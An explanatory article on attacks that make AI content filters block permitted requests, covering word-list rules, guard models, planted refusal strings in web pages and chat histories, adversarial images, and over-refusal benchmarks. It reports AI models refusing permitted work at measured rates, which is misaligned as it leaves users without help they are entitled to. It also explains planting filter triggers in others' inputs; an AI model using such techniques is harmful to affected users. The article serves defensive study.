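# How crafted inputs make AI content filters block permitted topics

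## What a content filter does and what a false-positive attack is

A content filter is any rule or model that decides whether a request to an AI system, or the system's reply, may pass. Companies that run chatbots, image tools and coding assistants use filters to stop material such as weapons instructions, and each filter is meant to enforce a written policy on what to allow. A false negative occurs when a filter passes forbidden material, and a false positive occurs when it blocks permitted material. Most security research on filters concerns false negatives, which attackers provoke with jailbreaks. A smaller body of work studies false-positive attacks, in which an attacker tries to make a filter block permitted material, such as an ordinary question about medication or a photograph of someone's dog.

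### One request through the layers

Operators usually use several filters, and a request has to pass all of them. In an invented example, a pharmacist asks a hospital's AI assistant how much paracetamol it takes to damage the liver. The hospital's policy allows the question because staff need the answer. But someone planning self-harm could ask it in the same words, so each filter has some chance of blocking it.

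Fixed rules take the least computation and often run first. A word rule blocks any text that contains a listed string. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a filter that checks prompts and replies for exact matches with up to 10,000 words or short phrases chosen by the operator (*Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*). Microsoft also accepts regular expressions, patterns that can each match many strings. For images and files, a hash rule computes a short fingerprint of the file and compares it with the fingerprints of known forbidden files. Rules like these are fast and predictable, as Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Shield to Target*, but they ignore context, so a rule that lists the word "overdose" treats a pharmacist and a person in danger the same way.

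If no rule matches, the request goes to a guard model, a separate model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, that labels a conversation safe or unsafe. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) defines a guard model for images and text as a function G(I, T) = (y, c), which takes an image I and a text T and returns a verdict y and, if the verdict is "unsafe", a risk category c such as violent crime. Some services run several such models at once. Microsoft, for example, runs both the prompt and the reply through an ensemble of classifiers. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the input checks run in parallel, and if any of them flags the input, the service discards the main model's work and returns a message the operator wrote in advance.

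The main model can also refuse by itself. Its developers train it, with human feedback and example dialogues, to decline certain requests. It refuses in ordinary prose and gives no separate verdict, so software that looks for a block signal will not find one.

Another classifier may check the main model's answer as it is being written. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this. An "exchange classifier" reads the prompt and then the reply in batches of tokens (the word fragments a model produces one after another), always with the prompt in view. To save computing power, a classifier that uses less of it runs first. In one version, this first classifier read everything and sent about 10% of traffic to the more accurate one, which alone could refuse. Other vendors check later. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, returns the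 scores for a streamed reply once the reply is complete.

Exact-match rules can be used at this end too. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) describes a small set of them as a backstop beside a learned guard, and warns against judging either one by how well the other performs. Even if the rules match their strings perfectly, that doesn't show how much harmful language gets through, and they aren't redundant just because the guard has broad coverage.

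What the pharmacist sees depends on which layer blocked the request. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three outcomes for software that calls its Claude models: a stop signal marked "refusal" when a classifier steps in, an error code when the input fails a validation check, and plain text when the model itself declines. The classifier's refusal returns status code 200, which marks a successful response, so an operator who monitors only error rates will not notice a surge of refusals. Later messages in the same conversation will also be refused until the caller removes or rewords the turn that triggered the refusal, so an attacker whose text gets into the history can block more than one reply.

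A false positive may leave the user with a worse answer rather than none. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a refused request can go automatically to another Claude model, which in some categories is less capable. The user may also be charged for a false positive, because as of September 2026 Anthropic bills for refusals in three categories even when the model has produced no output. Its stated reason is that it measures few false positives in those categories. *Refusals and fallback* also acknowledges that harmless work in cybersecurity, the life sciences and machine learning can trigger the classifiers.

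### Scores, thresholds and base rates

A learned filter typically produces a score, which is compared with a threshold to reach a verdict. OpenAI's service returns a number between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, along with a yes-or-no flag, and the company advises developers to use the numbers as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* describes a coarser control, in which the operator picks None, Low, Medium or High for each category, separately for prompts and replies, and chooses whether a detection blocks the text or only records it.

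A stricter filter catches more harmful requests but also blocks more permitted ones. As long as the scores of the two groups overlap, no threshold eliminates both errors, so designers have to choose a balance, usually by fixing the false-positive rate first. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, set their thresholds so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Adding a second threshold helps somewhat. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which covers classifiers that read the internal activations of Google's models, tracks the two kinds of error as separate targets and uses two thresholds, with a model that takes more compute handling the cases in between.

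Even a small false-positive rate can mean that most blocks are wrong, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a service receives 1,000,000 requests and 1,000 of them are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. The filter then blocks 950 harmful requests and 4,995 permitted ones, so about 84% of its blocks are wrong.

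| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Permitted | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| All requests | 5,945 | 994,055 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 5,945 blocks, 950 (16%) are correct. In general, if a share π of requests is harmful, and the filter catches a share r of those and wrongly blocks a share q of the others, the share of blocks that are correct is πr / (πr + (1 − π)q). With π this small, the result depends almost entirely on q. Catching every harmful request would raise the 16% only to 17%, whereas halving the false-positive rate q would raise it to 28%.

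Real filters can do better than the invented one. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries and that their successors refuse 0.05%. In the example above, 0.05% would mean about 500 wrong blocks, and roughly two blocks in three would be right. (Cunningham and colleagues give the 0.05% as the share of all traffic flagged. That count includes any correct flags, so it may slightly overstate the false positives.)

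But a single rate hides a lot of variation between topics. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced the first generation, found that the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder one. A chemist could therefore be wrongly blocked far more often than a casual user of the same product. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) shows a similar spread across categories of harm. It reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the scores separate harmful text from the rest. A perfect score is 1, and the values range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. They date from the model's release in September 2024 and depend partly on how common each category was in the test data, so they are only a rough guide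 to how often the filter errs in use.

All these rates are averages over the requests in the test, but an attacker looks for the inputs on which the filter fails. A filter with a tiny average error rate may still have inputs that trigger it nearly every time. *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025) reports short texts that made one version of Llama Guard block over 97% of the harmless requests they were attached to. Ordinary errors can also partly hide an attack. In the invented example, an attack that caused 200 extra refusals would raise the total number of blocks by about 3%, which an operator could easily attribute to chance.

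### The attack, defined

Zhang and colleagues also gave the attack a formal definition. In slightly simplified notation, let f be the filter, with f(m) = 1 if it blocks a request m and f(m) = 0 if it passes it. Let M be a set of permitted requests, and write m ⊕ a for the request m with the attacker's text a attached. The attack succeeds completely if

for every m in M: f(m) = 0 and f(m ⊕ a) = 1.

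Zhang and colleagues' own version divides each request into the words the user typed and a template that the user's software wraps around them. The attacker alters the template. This version also covers poisoning, where the attacker slips crafted examples into training data, replacing the filter f with a corrupted filter f′. They describe blocking every request in M as an ideal, and in their experiments they report the share of M that an attack blocks.

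For images, Shi and colleagues replace the attached text with a small change δ to the picture. The guard model must allow the original picture and reject the altered copy, whatever text a user might plausibly type with it. No pixel value may change by more than a small bound ε, so that people see no difference.

The formula must also require that the combined request is still permitted. If an attacker pasted a plain demand for bomb-making instructions into the pharmacist's question, the filter would be right to block the result, even though the pharmacist had done nothing wrong. Both teams deal with this indirectly, through stealth. Zhang and colleagues favour short texts with little similarity in meaning to known unsafe content, and Shi and colleagues require that the change be invisible. If the attached text is forbidden but unrelated to the request around it, whether the block is a false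 positive depends on whether the policy applies to the item as a whole or to any fragment of it.

An attacker who "persuades" a filter changes its verdict on some input but leaves the written policy unchanged. The hospital still permits discussion of liver toxicology, even if its filter blocks a question about it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a guard model, shows how this gap between policy and verdict arises. Its developers write a "constitution" before they generate any training data. For each topic, it lists the harmful behaviour to block and the legitimate contexts to preserve, such as journalism, victim support and legal discussion. Training then produces a learned boundary that approximates the written one, and an attacker looks for inputs on which the two differ. Poisoning shifts the learned boundary itself, perhaps for many inputs at once, but it also leaves the written policy unchanged.

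### Three attackers

The definition doesn't specify how the attacker's text reaches the filter or what the attacker gains. Three different kinds of people might want a filter to block permitted content.

One of them can alter a victim's requests. Zhang and colleagues imagine software that keeps its prompt templates in a configuration file. The attacker exploits a flaw to write to that file, or tricks the user into installing a doctored template, so that every later request carries the extra text. Someone with this much access could also crash the program, but Zhang and colleagues argue that their attack is stealthier. That seems right, since a crash suggests a fault on the user's machine, whereas a refusal suggests a problem with the provider or the user's own question. Still, the attacker must first get the text into the victim's software.

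Another attacker plants content that other people will submit, without touching the victim's machine. In a scenario described by Shi and colleagues, a rival of an image-editing service posts subtly altered landscapes and pet photographs on public sites. When people download these pictures and upload them to the service, its guard model rejects them. This attack is easier to start but harder to target, because the attacker can't control who downloads the pictures or what they type. Shi and colleagues also assume that the attacker has the guard model's weights, which is realistic for openly published guards but much less so for proprietary ones.

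An attacker may also want to keep his own material from being read. For example, a malware author who expects an AI scanner to inspect his program can include text that makes the scanner refuse. The file is harmful, but the case still fits the definition because the defender's request to have it analysed is permitted. The attacker exploits the fact that a refusal does not show whether the file is malicious. *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of AI screening for biological designs, shows the same problem with no attacker involved. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 82.8% of the toxin sequences it received and 37.6% of the benign ones. Its refusals therefore carried some information about hazard, but they did not establish that the model had screened anything. The measured share of hazards caught changed by an order of magnitude depending on whether refusals counted as detections. The malware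 author benefits if the system around the scanner fails open, meaning that it lets a file through when the check gives no answer. He gains little if the system fails closed and holds the file back.

### Over-refusal and exhausted computing power

Over-refusal is a model's refusal of permitted requests when nobody is attacking it. It probably comes from many of the same mistaken associations that attackers exploit, and users usually cannot tell whether an attacker caused a refusal. But over-refusal and false-positive attacks need different measurements. A developer can reduce over-refusal by collecting the harmless requests that people actually send, retraining on those the model declined, and checking that the average refusal rate falls. That average is of little use for measuring vulnerability to an attacker, who will search for the mistakes that remain.

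Attacks that only exhaust computing power also deny people service. Zhou and colleagues planted text that made guard models reason at great length before giving a verdict. The guards produced 13 to 63 times as many tokens as normal, and in one multi-agent system the delay grew by a factor of up to 148. The attack's formal objective is to maximise the computation needed to run the model, regardless of the verdict. Shi and colleagues call their own attack a "logical" denial of service to mark the difference, since it makes the guard model answer promptly but wrongly.

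Both kinds of attack can still lead to the refusal of a permitted request. Suppose the operator caps how long the guard model may reason, and the planted text makes the model reach that cap before it gives a verdict. Zhou and colleagues note that a system that fails open then lets unsafe actions through, while one that fails closed turns legitimate users away. A system that fails closed can therefore refuse a permitted request even though no classifier labelled it unsafe.

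## Word lists, reserved strings and canned refusals

A word rule is simple enough to write as a formula. If L is its list of strings and x is the text, and 1 again stands for a block, the rule is

f(x) = 1 if any string in L occurs in x, and f(x) = 0 otherwise.

Nothing else about x affects the result, so if s is a listed string, then f(m ⊕ s) = 1 for every request m, however harmless. Anyone who can attach s to other people's requests can therefore block all of them, which is the ideal case in Zhang and colleagues' definition of the attack. The attacker needs only one listed string and a way to get it into text that the rule will check, with no need for model weights or a long search for a trigger. The victim can't undo the match by explaining the request's purpose, because adding words around a string doesn't remove it.

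### The Scunthorpe problem

This kind of matching blocked harmless text by accident long before anyone used it as an attack. For a short time in 1996, the internet provider AOL prevented residents of Scunthorpe, a town in northern England, from registering. Its software searched the registration form for offensive strings, and the second to fifth letters of the town's name spell one. According to Vice, AOL learned of the fault when a resident, Doug Blackie, tried to sign up. Tedium (2016) reports that customer support told one user his town was now called "Sconthope", and that a spokeswoman confirmed the renaming to the local newspaper while technicians worked to remove the block.

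Programmers still call this the Scunthorpe problem. Twenty years later, Facebook users could write the town's name in a post but couldn't pay to promote the post, according to The Independent's *Facebook bans users from promoting posts with the word ‘Scunthorpe’ in them*. In 2020 Twitter's filter kept the surname of Dominic Cummings, an adviser to the British prime minister, out of the site's trending topics. Several misspellings of his name trended instead, according to a report quoted in Language Log's *The Scunthorpe effect rides again*.

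Operators usually fix accidental matches by exempting specific words. They can also make the rule match whole words only, so that it ignores a listed word when it appears inside a longer one. Neither fix stops an attacker, who can write the listed word itself.

### ChatGPT's blocked names

In late November 2024, ChatGPT users discovered that it couldn't write the name David Mayer. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024), the chatbot would start to answer "Who is David Mayer?", then delete its text and show the message "I'm unable to produce a response." Cuthbertson reported in *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* (2024) that this ended the chat, so users had to open a new one to continue.

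404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that the name ended the chat wherever it appeared in a prompt, so the question didn't have to be about Mayer. The names of two American law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, also broke the chatbot, according to the same article. The Berkman Klein Center (2024), the Harvard institute that Zittrain directs, quoted him comparing the result to Windows' "blue screen of death". By early December, Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) had listed five names that still had this effect, most of which users had found by trial and error.

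Ars Technica attributed the behaviour to a hard-coded filter that stops the model's output before it reaches the user. That seems right. The names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API, which developers' software uses to call the models, so the rule must have been in the ChatGPT application and not in the model. Half-written answers disappeared, which also suggests that the rule checked the output. If so, a name in the prompt probably ended the chat because the model tended to repeat it.

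OpenAI first said that ChatGPT may withhold certain information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" the name David Mayer, and it lifted the block. The company didn't answer Ars Technica's questions about the other names.

Ars Technica traced the filter to Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whose name was also on the list. ChatGPT had named Hood among those found guilty in a bribery case, but his lawyers said he was the one who had reported the bribes to the authorities (Fortune, 2023). Hood threatened to sue and gave OpenAI 28 days to act, and in April 2023 the company agreed to filter out the false statements. Ars Technica suggested that the first rule blocking a name may date from then. Turley had also complained publicly that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment scandal about him.

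Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* called this explanation speculation. Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, replied that OpenAI knew of his reporting and hadn't disputed it. A company's silence is weak evidence, and the pattern has exceptions. Mark Walters, a radio host who sued OpenAI for defamation, wasn't blocked, while Turley said he had never sued and OpenAI had never contacted him. The link to Hood is still plausible, because a developer facing a 28-day deadline can add a name to a list much faster than it can train a model to stop inventing things about one person.

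Such a rule blocks far more than false statements, though. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a pupil called David Mayer. The rule also gave outsiders a way to end other people's sessions. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, placed the name in barely legible lettering in a picture of a mathematical equation. ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture, and a user who hadn't noticed the lettering would not have known why.

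Ars Technica predicted that a name on a web page would work in the same way, though Goodside had shown this only with the image. ChatGPT would probably be unable to answer questions about the magazine's own article, which contained the names, and a site owner could add a name to a page to keep ChatGPT from processing it. If the rule did check only the output, a planted name would have worked only when the model repeated it, which is likely when a user asks for a transcription but less certain with a short summary.

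The canned refusal made the attack easier. It gave no reason, so a victim couldn't tell a planted name from a technical fault. It was also easy to recognise, so anyone could check whether a name was on the list by typing it in. Users and reporters pieced together part of the list this way in about a week, without access to OpenAI's systems.

### Anthropic's test string

OpenAI's list was not public, but Anthropic published a string in its own documentation that made its Claude models refuse every time. Developers could use it to test how their software handled refusals. From the Claude 4 models onwards, a classifier could stop a reply while the model was still writing it. The software might already have shown the user half a sentence, and it had to supply its own explanation because the interface didn't send one.

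Developers who want to test such code need a way to trigger a refusal on demand. Anthropic's documentation of September 2025 offered a long fixed string that they could send as a prompt for this purpose. Testing with a request that breaks the rules would be awkward, and the classifier might not react the same way each time. Antivirus companies similarly use the EICAR file, which is harmless but which their products flag by design so that customers can check that the scanner is working.

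The test string produced the same "refusal" signal as a real policy breach, along with any text the model had already written. At that time the response included no category or explanation, so a program receiving it had no direct way to tell a test from a real breach.

The trouble was that the rule didn't depend on who had written the string. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, lists places where an attacker could put it, including form fields, documents that an application retrieves to answer a question, error logs, and chats that several people share. He adds that the string would also reveal which company's model an application was using, since only Claude reacted to it. (Anthropic documented a second string, for testing how software handles hidden reasoning, but Frichette found it unreliable in limited tests.)

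Frichette describes the problem as an integration risk and not a vulnerability in Claude itself, which is only partly convincing. Application developers do decide what text goes into the prompt, but an assistant that summarises web pages has to include text by strangers, and Anthropic could have kept the test switch out of the text altogether. One reader of a blog post about the string predicted that Anthropic would make roughly this change, accepting the trigger in the body of the API request but not in the input. This would help because a web page can supply text to someone else's request but can't change the request's settings. Engineers call the weaker design in-band signalling, because the commands travel in the same channel as the content.

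### Why one copy kept stopping the conversation

A single copy of the string could block many replies. The model doesn't retain earlier turns by itself, so the chat application usually stores the conversation and resends all of it, including the string, with each new message.

In another invented example, the hospital pharmacist asks her assistant how to store a vaccine. The application sends only that question and receives an answer. She then asks for a summary of a supplier's web page, but someone has put the test string in the page's footer. The application fetches the page and sends its text along with the conversation so far. The string triggers the rule, and the pharmacist receives a refusal.

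She gives up on the page and asks when the pharmacy closes on Sunday. This third message has nothing to do with the supplier, but the application again sends the whole conversation, including the text of the page, so the rule finds the string and she gets another refusal. The same happens with her fourth and fifth messages. Rewording her latest question doesn't help, because the match is in an earlier turn that she may not be able to see.

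In symbols, let uₖ be her kth message with any material fetched for it, and aₖ the reply. At turn n the application sends

hₙ = u₁ ⊕ a₁ ⊕ u₂ ⊕ a₂ ⊕ … ⊕ uₙ.

If the string s occurs in u₂, it occurs in every hₙ from n = 2 onwards, so f(hₙ) = 1 for the rest of the conversation. Deleting the refused reply a₂ leaves s in place. To stop this, the application has to remove or rewrite u₂, or start with an empty history.

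*The Refusal String Attack*, a clawtom post written by an AI agent built on Claude, describes a real case. The agent ran on a schedule and regularly fetched its own Wikipedia talk page, which anyone with an account can edit. Someone left the refusal string there with the comment "well, it's time to test the claude killswitch". After that, each session ended when the agent fetched the page.

According to the post, finding the cause took twelve hours. The sessions ended without an error message, and the first clue was a set of usage-policy violations in the logs, which suggested that the agent was doing something wrong. The agent and its maintainer first removed the Wikipedia task, but the failures continued, probably because the saved context from earlier runs already contained the string. The eventual repair supports this explanation, since it included clearing out the old context as well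 as adding code to replace the string before it reached the model. These details come from the agent's own post, but they match what resending the history would produce.

### People who wanted Claude to stop

Some site owners planted the string to keep Claude away from their work. Aphyr, a software blogger annoyed by how much machine-written spam he was receiving, added it to every page of his site. When he asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 what was on one of the pages, the app paused the chat and displayed a message saying that the model's safety filters had flagged it.

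In Aphyr's tests, Claude often used a stored copy of a page instead of downloading it again, so he expected the change to take several days to have an effect. Claude also ignored the string in page headers and ordinary paragraphs, and reacted only when he had formatted it as code. He didn't establish why, but the software that prepares web pages for Claude may have altered or dropped the string when it wasn't formatted as code, which would prevent an exact match.

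Other developers considered putting the string in their code repositories. cerement thought the easiest place was the instruction file that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, looks for in a project. But many programmers take such a file as a sign that the author uses AI, whatever the file contains, so a developer who added one to keep Claude out might be mistaken for an AI user.

Whether these uses count as attacks depends on whose permission matters. Aphyr was protecting his own pages, but Anthropic's policy presumably allowed readers to ask Claude about them. The refusal ended a reader's conversation just as it would have if a stranger had planted the string.

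Other possible uses are plainly hostile. In *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, Olejnik considers an automated assessment in which a model reads a submitted document and decides which checks to run. If the document contains the string in a comment or footer, the model stops before choosing any checks. The record of the stop can look like a normal completion, so a carelessly built system might treat the unexamined document as assessed. Frichette describes a similar trick in which one customer of a shared service triggers refusals in his own sessions so that an automated compliance checker can't act on them.

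Olejnik also notes that ordinary words associated with danger can cause refusals, but that their effect depends on policy and context, which makes them less predictable for attackers than the reserved string was.

### The patch

Frichette reports that Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026 and that the string no longer causes a refusal. Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* no longer mentioned the string by the middle of that month, and the current documentation doesn't mention it either. This is consistent with a patch, but removing a string from the documentation doesn't disable it, so the evidence that it stopped working is Frichette's statement.

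Even after the patch, Anthropic still instructs developers to reset the conversation after a refusal. Any text that triggers a real classifier can therefore keep blocking a conversation, as the test string did, if the classifier flags the history each time it is processed. Refusals are now somewhat easier to diagnose because they usually come with a policy category and a short explanation.

Persistence is milder when an application passes refused requests to a second Claude model. Anthropic explains that once a conversation has switched models, later requests go straight to the second model for about an hour, to avoid paying for attempts on the first that would predictably fail. But if the original refusal was a false positive, the user may spend that hour with a model they didn't choose, even for questions the first model would have answered.

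### Where fixed rules still work well

Fixed rules are still useful. They need very little computing power, since a program can search a text for thousands of strings in a single pass, and they always produce the same result for the same text. Once the Claude-based agent's maintainer had found the string on the talk page, the cause was certain, and a line of text replacement removed it. OpenAI could restore the name David Mayer by lifting one block, without retraining a model or risking side effects on other names.

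An operator can read a word list and remove entries that look likely to block innocent text. The operator can also run the list over old conversations and count what each entry would have blocked. A learned guard has no list to read, and testing it on old conversations gives an error rate but no general description of what else it would block.

The rules work best for strings that are wrong in every context and that an attacker can't easily obtain. A company might block any reply that contains one of its own passwords. No legitimate answer needs the password, and an outsider who doesn't know it can't plant it to cause a refusal. Fingerprints of known illegal images are also hard to exploit, because an attacker normally needs a copy of the illegal file to produce an exact match. A person's name has neither property, since it belongs in many legitimate conversations and anyone can type it.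 Anthropic's test string had no place in ordinary conversation, so it would almost never have blocked anyone by accident, but once it was published, anyone who could edit a web page could plant it there.

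## Why learned filters mistake permitted topics for forbidden ones

Training can make a guard model react to some words almost as if it had a word list. Its developers train it on thousands of requests labelled harmful or permitted, adjusting it until its verdicts match the labels. The model can match them without learning what makes a request harmful. If most requests for help with violence contain the word "kill", reacting to that word will usually give the right verdict. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on something that merely accompanies harm in its training data.

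### How "kill" blocks a programming question

Take an invented filter that gives every word a weight, adds up the weights and blocks the request if the total is above 1. Its training data contain 5,000 harmful and 5,000 permitted requests, and "kill" appears in 400 of the harmful ones and 20 of the permitted ones. A simple way to set the word's weight is to take the logarithm of that ratio:

w(kill) = ln(400 / 20) ≈ 3.0.

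"How", "Python" and "process" are more common in permitted requests, so they get negative weights of −0.5, −0.7 and −0.3. All other words get zero. A programmer now asks "How do I kill a Python process?", which is the usual way of asking how to stop a running program. The score is

−0.5 + 3.0 − 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.5,

and the filter blocks the question. With "stop" in place of "kill" the score would be −1.5.

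The developer could fix this by lowering the weight of "Python" to −2, which brings the score down to 0.2. But then "How do I kill a Python developer?" scores 0.5 and passes too. A sum of separate weights can't represent that "kill" is harmless when its object is a process.

A guard built on a language model can distinguish harmful from harmless uses of a word because it interprets each word using the words around it. Whether it learns this distinction depends on its training data. If "kill" hardly ever appears there in a harmless sense, checking the verb's object does little to reduce the model's training error.

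Something like this seems to have happened with guards against prompt injection, which is text planted in data so that a model reading it will treat it as an instruction. Such text often includes a command to ignore earlier instructions. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, describe a guard that flagged a question about whether a programmer could ignore a warning in his code. The guard's attention weights, which indicate how much it draws on each word, were concentrated on "ignore". Attention weights don't prove which word caused the flag, but the same failure appeared in Li and Liu's larger test of 339 harmless prompts containing words typical of injection attacks. Four openly available guards each wrongly flagged more than 40% of the prompts.

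Shortcuts don't have to be alarming words. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for them in the training data of WildGuard, an open guard model, with a measure called local mutual information. For a word w and a label y it is

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log( p(y | w) / p(y) ),

which is high when the word is common and its presence makes the label more likely. The five strongest signs of a permitted request turned out to be the question mark and the words "I", "What", "How" and "can". Permitted examples were mostly questions, while harmful ones tended to be commands, probably because another model had generated many of them to a pattern. A guard trained on such data may distrust a harmless command simply because it is a command.

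To test this, Tasawong and colleagues gave the guards meaningless lists of words drawn at random from the 100 most strongly associated with harm. WildGuard and a second guard, NemoGuard, generally rejected these lists more often than lists drawn from the whole vocabulary, and rejected more of them as they grew longer. The lists contained no requests, so the words themselves must have caused the rejections.

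### Insults with "not" in front

Earlier filters made similar errors. In February 2017, Google launched its Perspective API, which scores how toxic a comment is, after training it on comments that panels of ten people had rated. Later that month, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, negated nine rude sentences from the service's own website. "It's stupid and wrong" scored 89%, while "It's not stupid and wrong" scored 83%. Negation lowered the scores by only 6 to 15 points, and no negated sentence scored below 65%.

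Nine hand-picked sentences aren't enough to estimate an error rate, and some of the negated versions are unnatural. But negation lowered the scores so little that the insulting word must have outweighed the grammar around it. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026), a study of the same weakness, reports that the service had not improved significantly since then.

Perspective also gave high toxicity scores to harmless comments that mentioned a race, religion or gender. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) traces this to the training data, in which most comments containing such terms were toxic. The raters had mostly labelled those comments correctly, but too few ordinary comments contained the terms, so the model learned to associate the terms with abuse. More examples of people mentioning their religion in passing might have fixed this, but more careful labelling would not have.

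### XSTest and OR-Bench

Chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests make the same kind of mistake. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), one of the test sets built to measure it, has 250 safe questions written by hand, 25 for each of ten ways a safe question can resemble an unsafe one. Some use a word with two meanings or a figure of speech, and others ask about a historical atrocity or violence in a video game. Another 200 questions are unsafe counterparts with minimal changes, so that "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". Without these unsafe questions, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

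Röttger and colleagues labelled all the replies by hand. With its original system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation), Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. It did worst on questions that named a harmless setting, fully refusing 24 out of 25. Without the system prompt, it fully refused 14%, including a request for help beating a partner at checkers. GPT-4 refused 6.4%, mostly questions about the private details of fictional characters. A model from the company Mistral refused under 1% of the safe questions but fully answered most of the unsafe ones.

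Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to "lexical overfitting", or excessive sensitivity to particular words. They cite earlier work on biased training data, including a 2018 study by Dixon and colleagues, as a precedent. The pattern of errors fits this explanation, but they couldn't check it directly because Meta and Mistral had not published their training data.

XSTest soon became too easy. By 2024, Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all of its safe questions, according to *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024). Cui and colleagues automated the writing of harder ones. They had a lightly restricted model write harmful requests and then rewrite each one into five harmless requests on a similar theme. Three other models voted on whether each result was safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused. The benchmark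 also has 600 harmful prompts for comparison.

| Developer | Earlier model | Refused | Later model | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | 57.4% | GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | 12.7% |
| Meta | Llama 2 70B | 96.0% | Llama 3.1 70B | 3.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 91.0% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.8% |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Pro | 9.7% | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.0% |

The table gives refusal rates on the hard subset. Most developers sharply reduced over-refusal between versions, while Google's rate rose as its models became safer. Across all 32 models in the study, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The models therefore differed mainly in how readily they refused, and only a few were much better than the rest at telling safe prompts from harmful ones.

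The percentages for the hard subset are a poor guide to everyday use, because Cui and colleagues chose its prompts for having been refused by models. The models may also have been right to refuse some of them. Cui and colleagues estimate that if a tenth of the prompts were harmful before the vote, about 1.8% of those that passed it would still be harmful. In a set of 80,000, that would be about 1,450 prompts, more than the hard subset contains. Selecting for refusals would tend to collect these harmful prompts, so unless further checks removed them, a model with a low refusal rate on the hard subset may be answering some questions it shouldn't.

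Tasawong and colleagues' results suggest why a filter can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other. WildGuard was right 98.4% of the time when it blocked an XSTest prompt, but only 39.9% of the time when it blocked an OR-Bench prompt. Part of the gap may come from different proportions of harmful prompts in the two tests, but the safe prompts also differ in wording. Safe prompts in XSTest, like those in WildGuard's training data, contain about twice as many words associated with safety as with harm. In OR-Bench, the proportions are reversed.

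Removing the shortcut also makes a filter miss more harmful prompts, because the shortcut often gives the right answer. Tasawong and colleagues estimated the shortcut's effect by shuffling the words of each prompt, which destroys the meaning but keeps the vocabulary. They then subtracted part of the shuffled prompt's score from the original score. Doing this for words associated with harm raised the share of WildGuard's blocks that were correct from 69.2% to 75.0%, averaged over six tests, but lowered the share of harmful prompts it caught from 93.6% to 86.3%.

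### Results from 2026

Several newer guards are much less sensitive to single words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which introduces a guard called LLaDA-Guard, tested several guards on Li and Liu's 339 harmless prompts. Llama Guard 4 flagged none of the prompts with one or two suspicious words and 2.65% of those with three. The rates for Qwen3Guard were 0%, 0.88% and 3.54%. Granite did worst, rising from 1.77% with one such word to 10.62% with three, while LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma flagged nothing. But this is not quite progress on the original problem, because these guards look for harmful content in general, while the guards that failed in 2024 were built to detect injections. Li and Liu had already found that an older general guard, Llama Guard 3, did well on the same prompts.

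Training a main model to resist injections can still teach it shortcuts. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that inserting one token common in attacks into a harmless prompt raised false refusals by up to 50%. Placing a harmless task late in the prompt, where injected text often sits, raised rejection rates from below 10% to as much as 90%. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested similarly trained models as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. The models wrongly refused 25–71% of harmless content, yet missed 73–86% of the attacks that lacked the familiar surface signs. Models that were simply too strict should have caught more of those attacks.

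Evidence on the newest chatbots comes from narrower tests. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) gave each of nine models 1,490 requests about laboratory protocols. Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 106 of them (7.1%), and the other eight, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, refused none. Yet in the *BioFirewall* study, Claude Sonnet 5 often refused even benign sequences. The two tests used different Claude models and different tasks, and a model that readily helps with a laboratory procedure may still refuse to screen proteins for toxicity.

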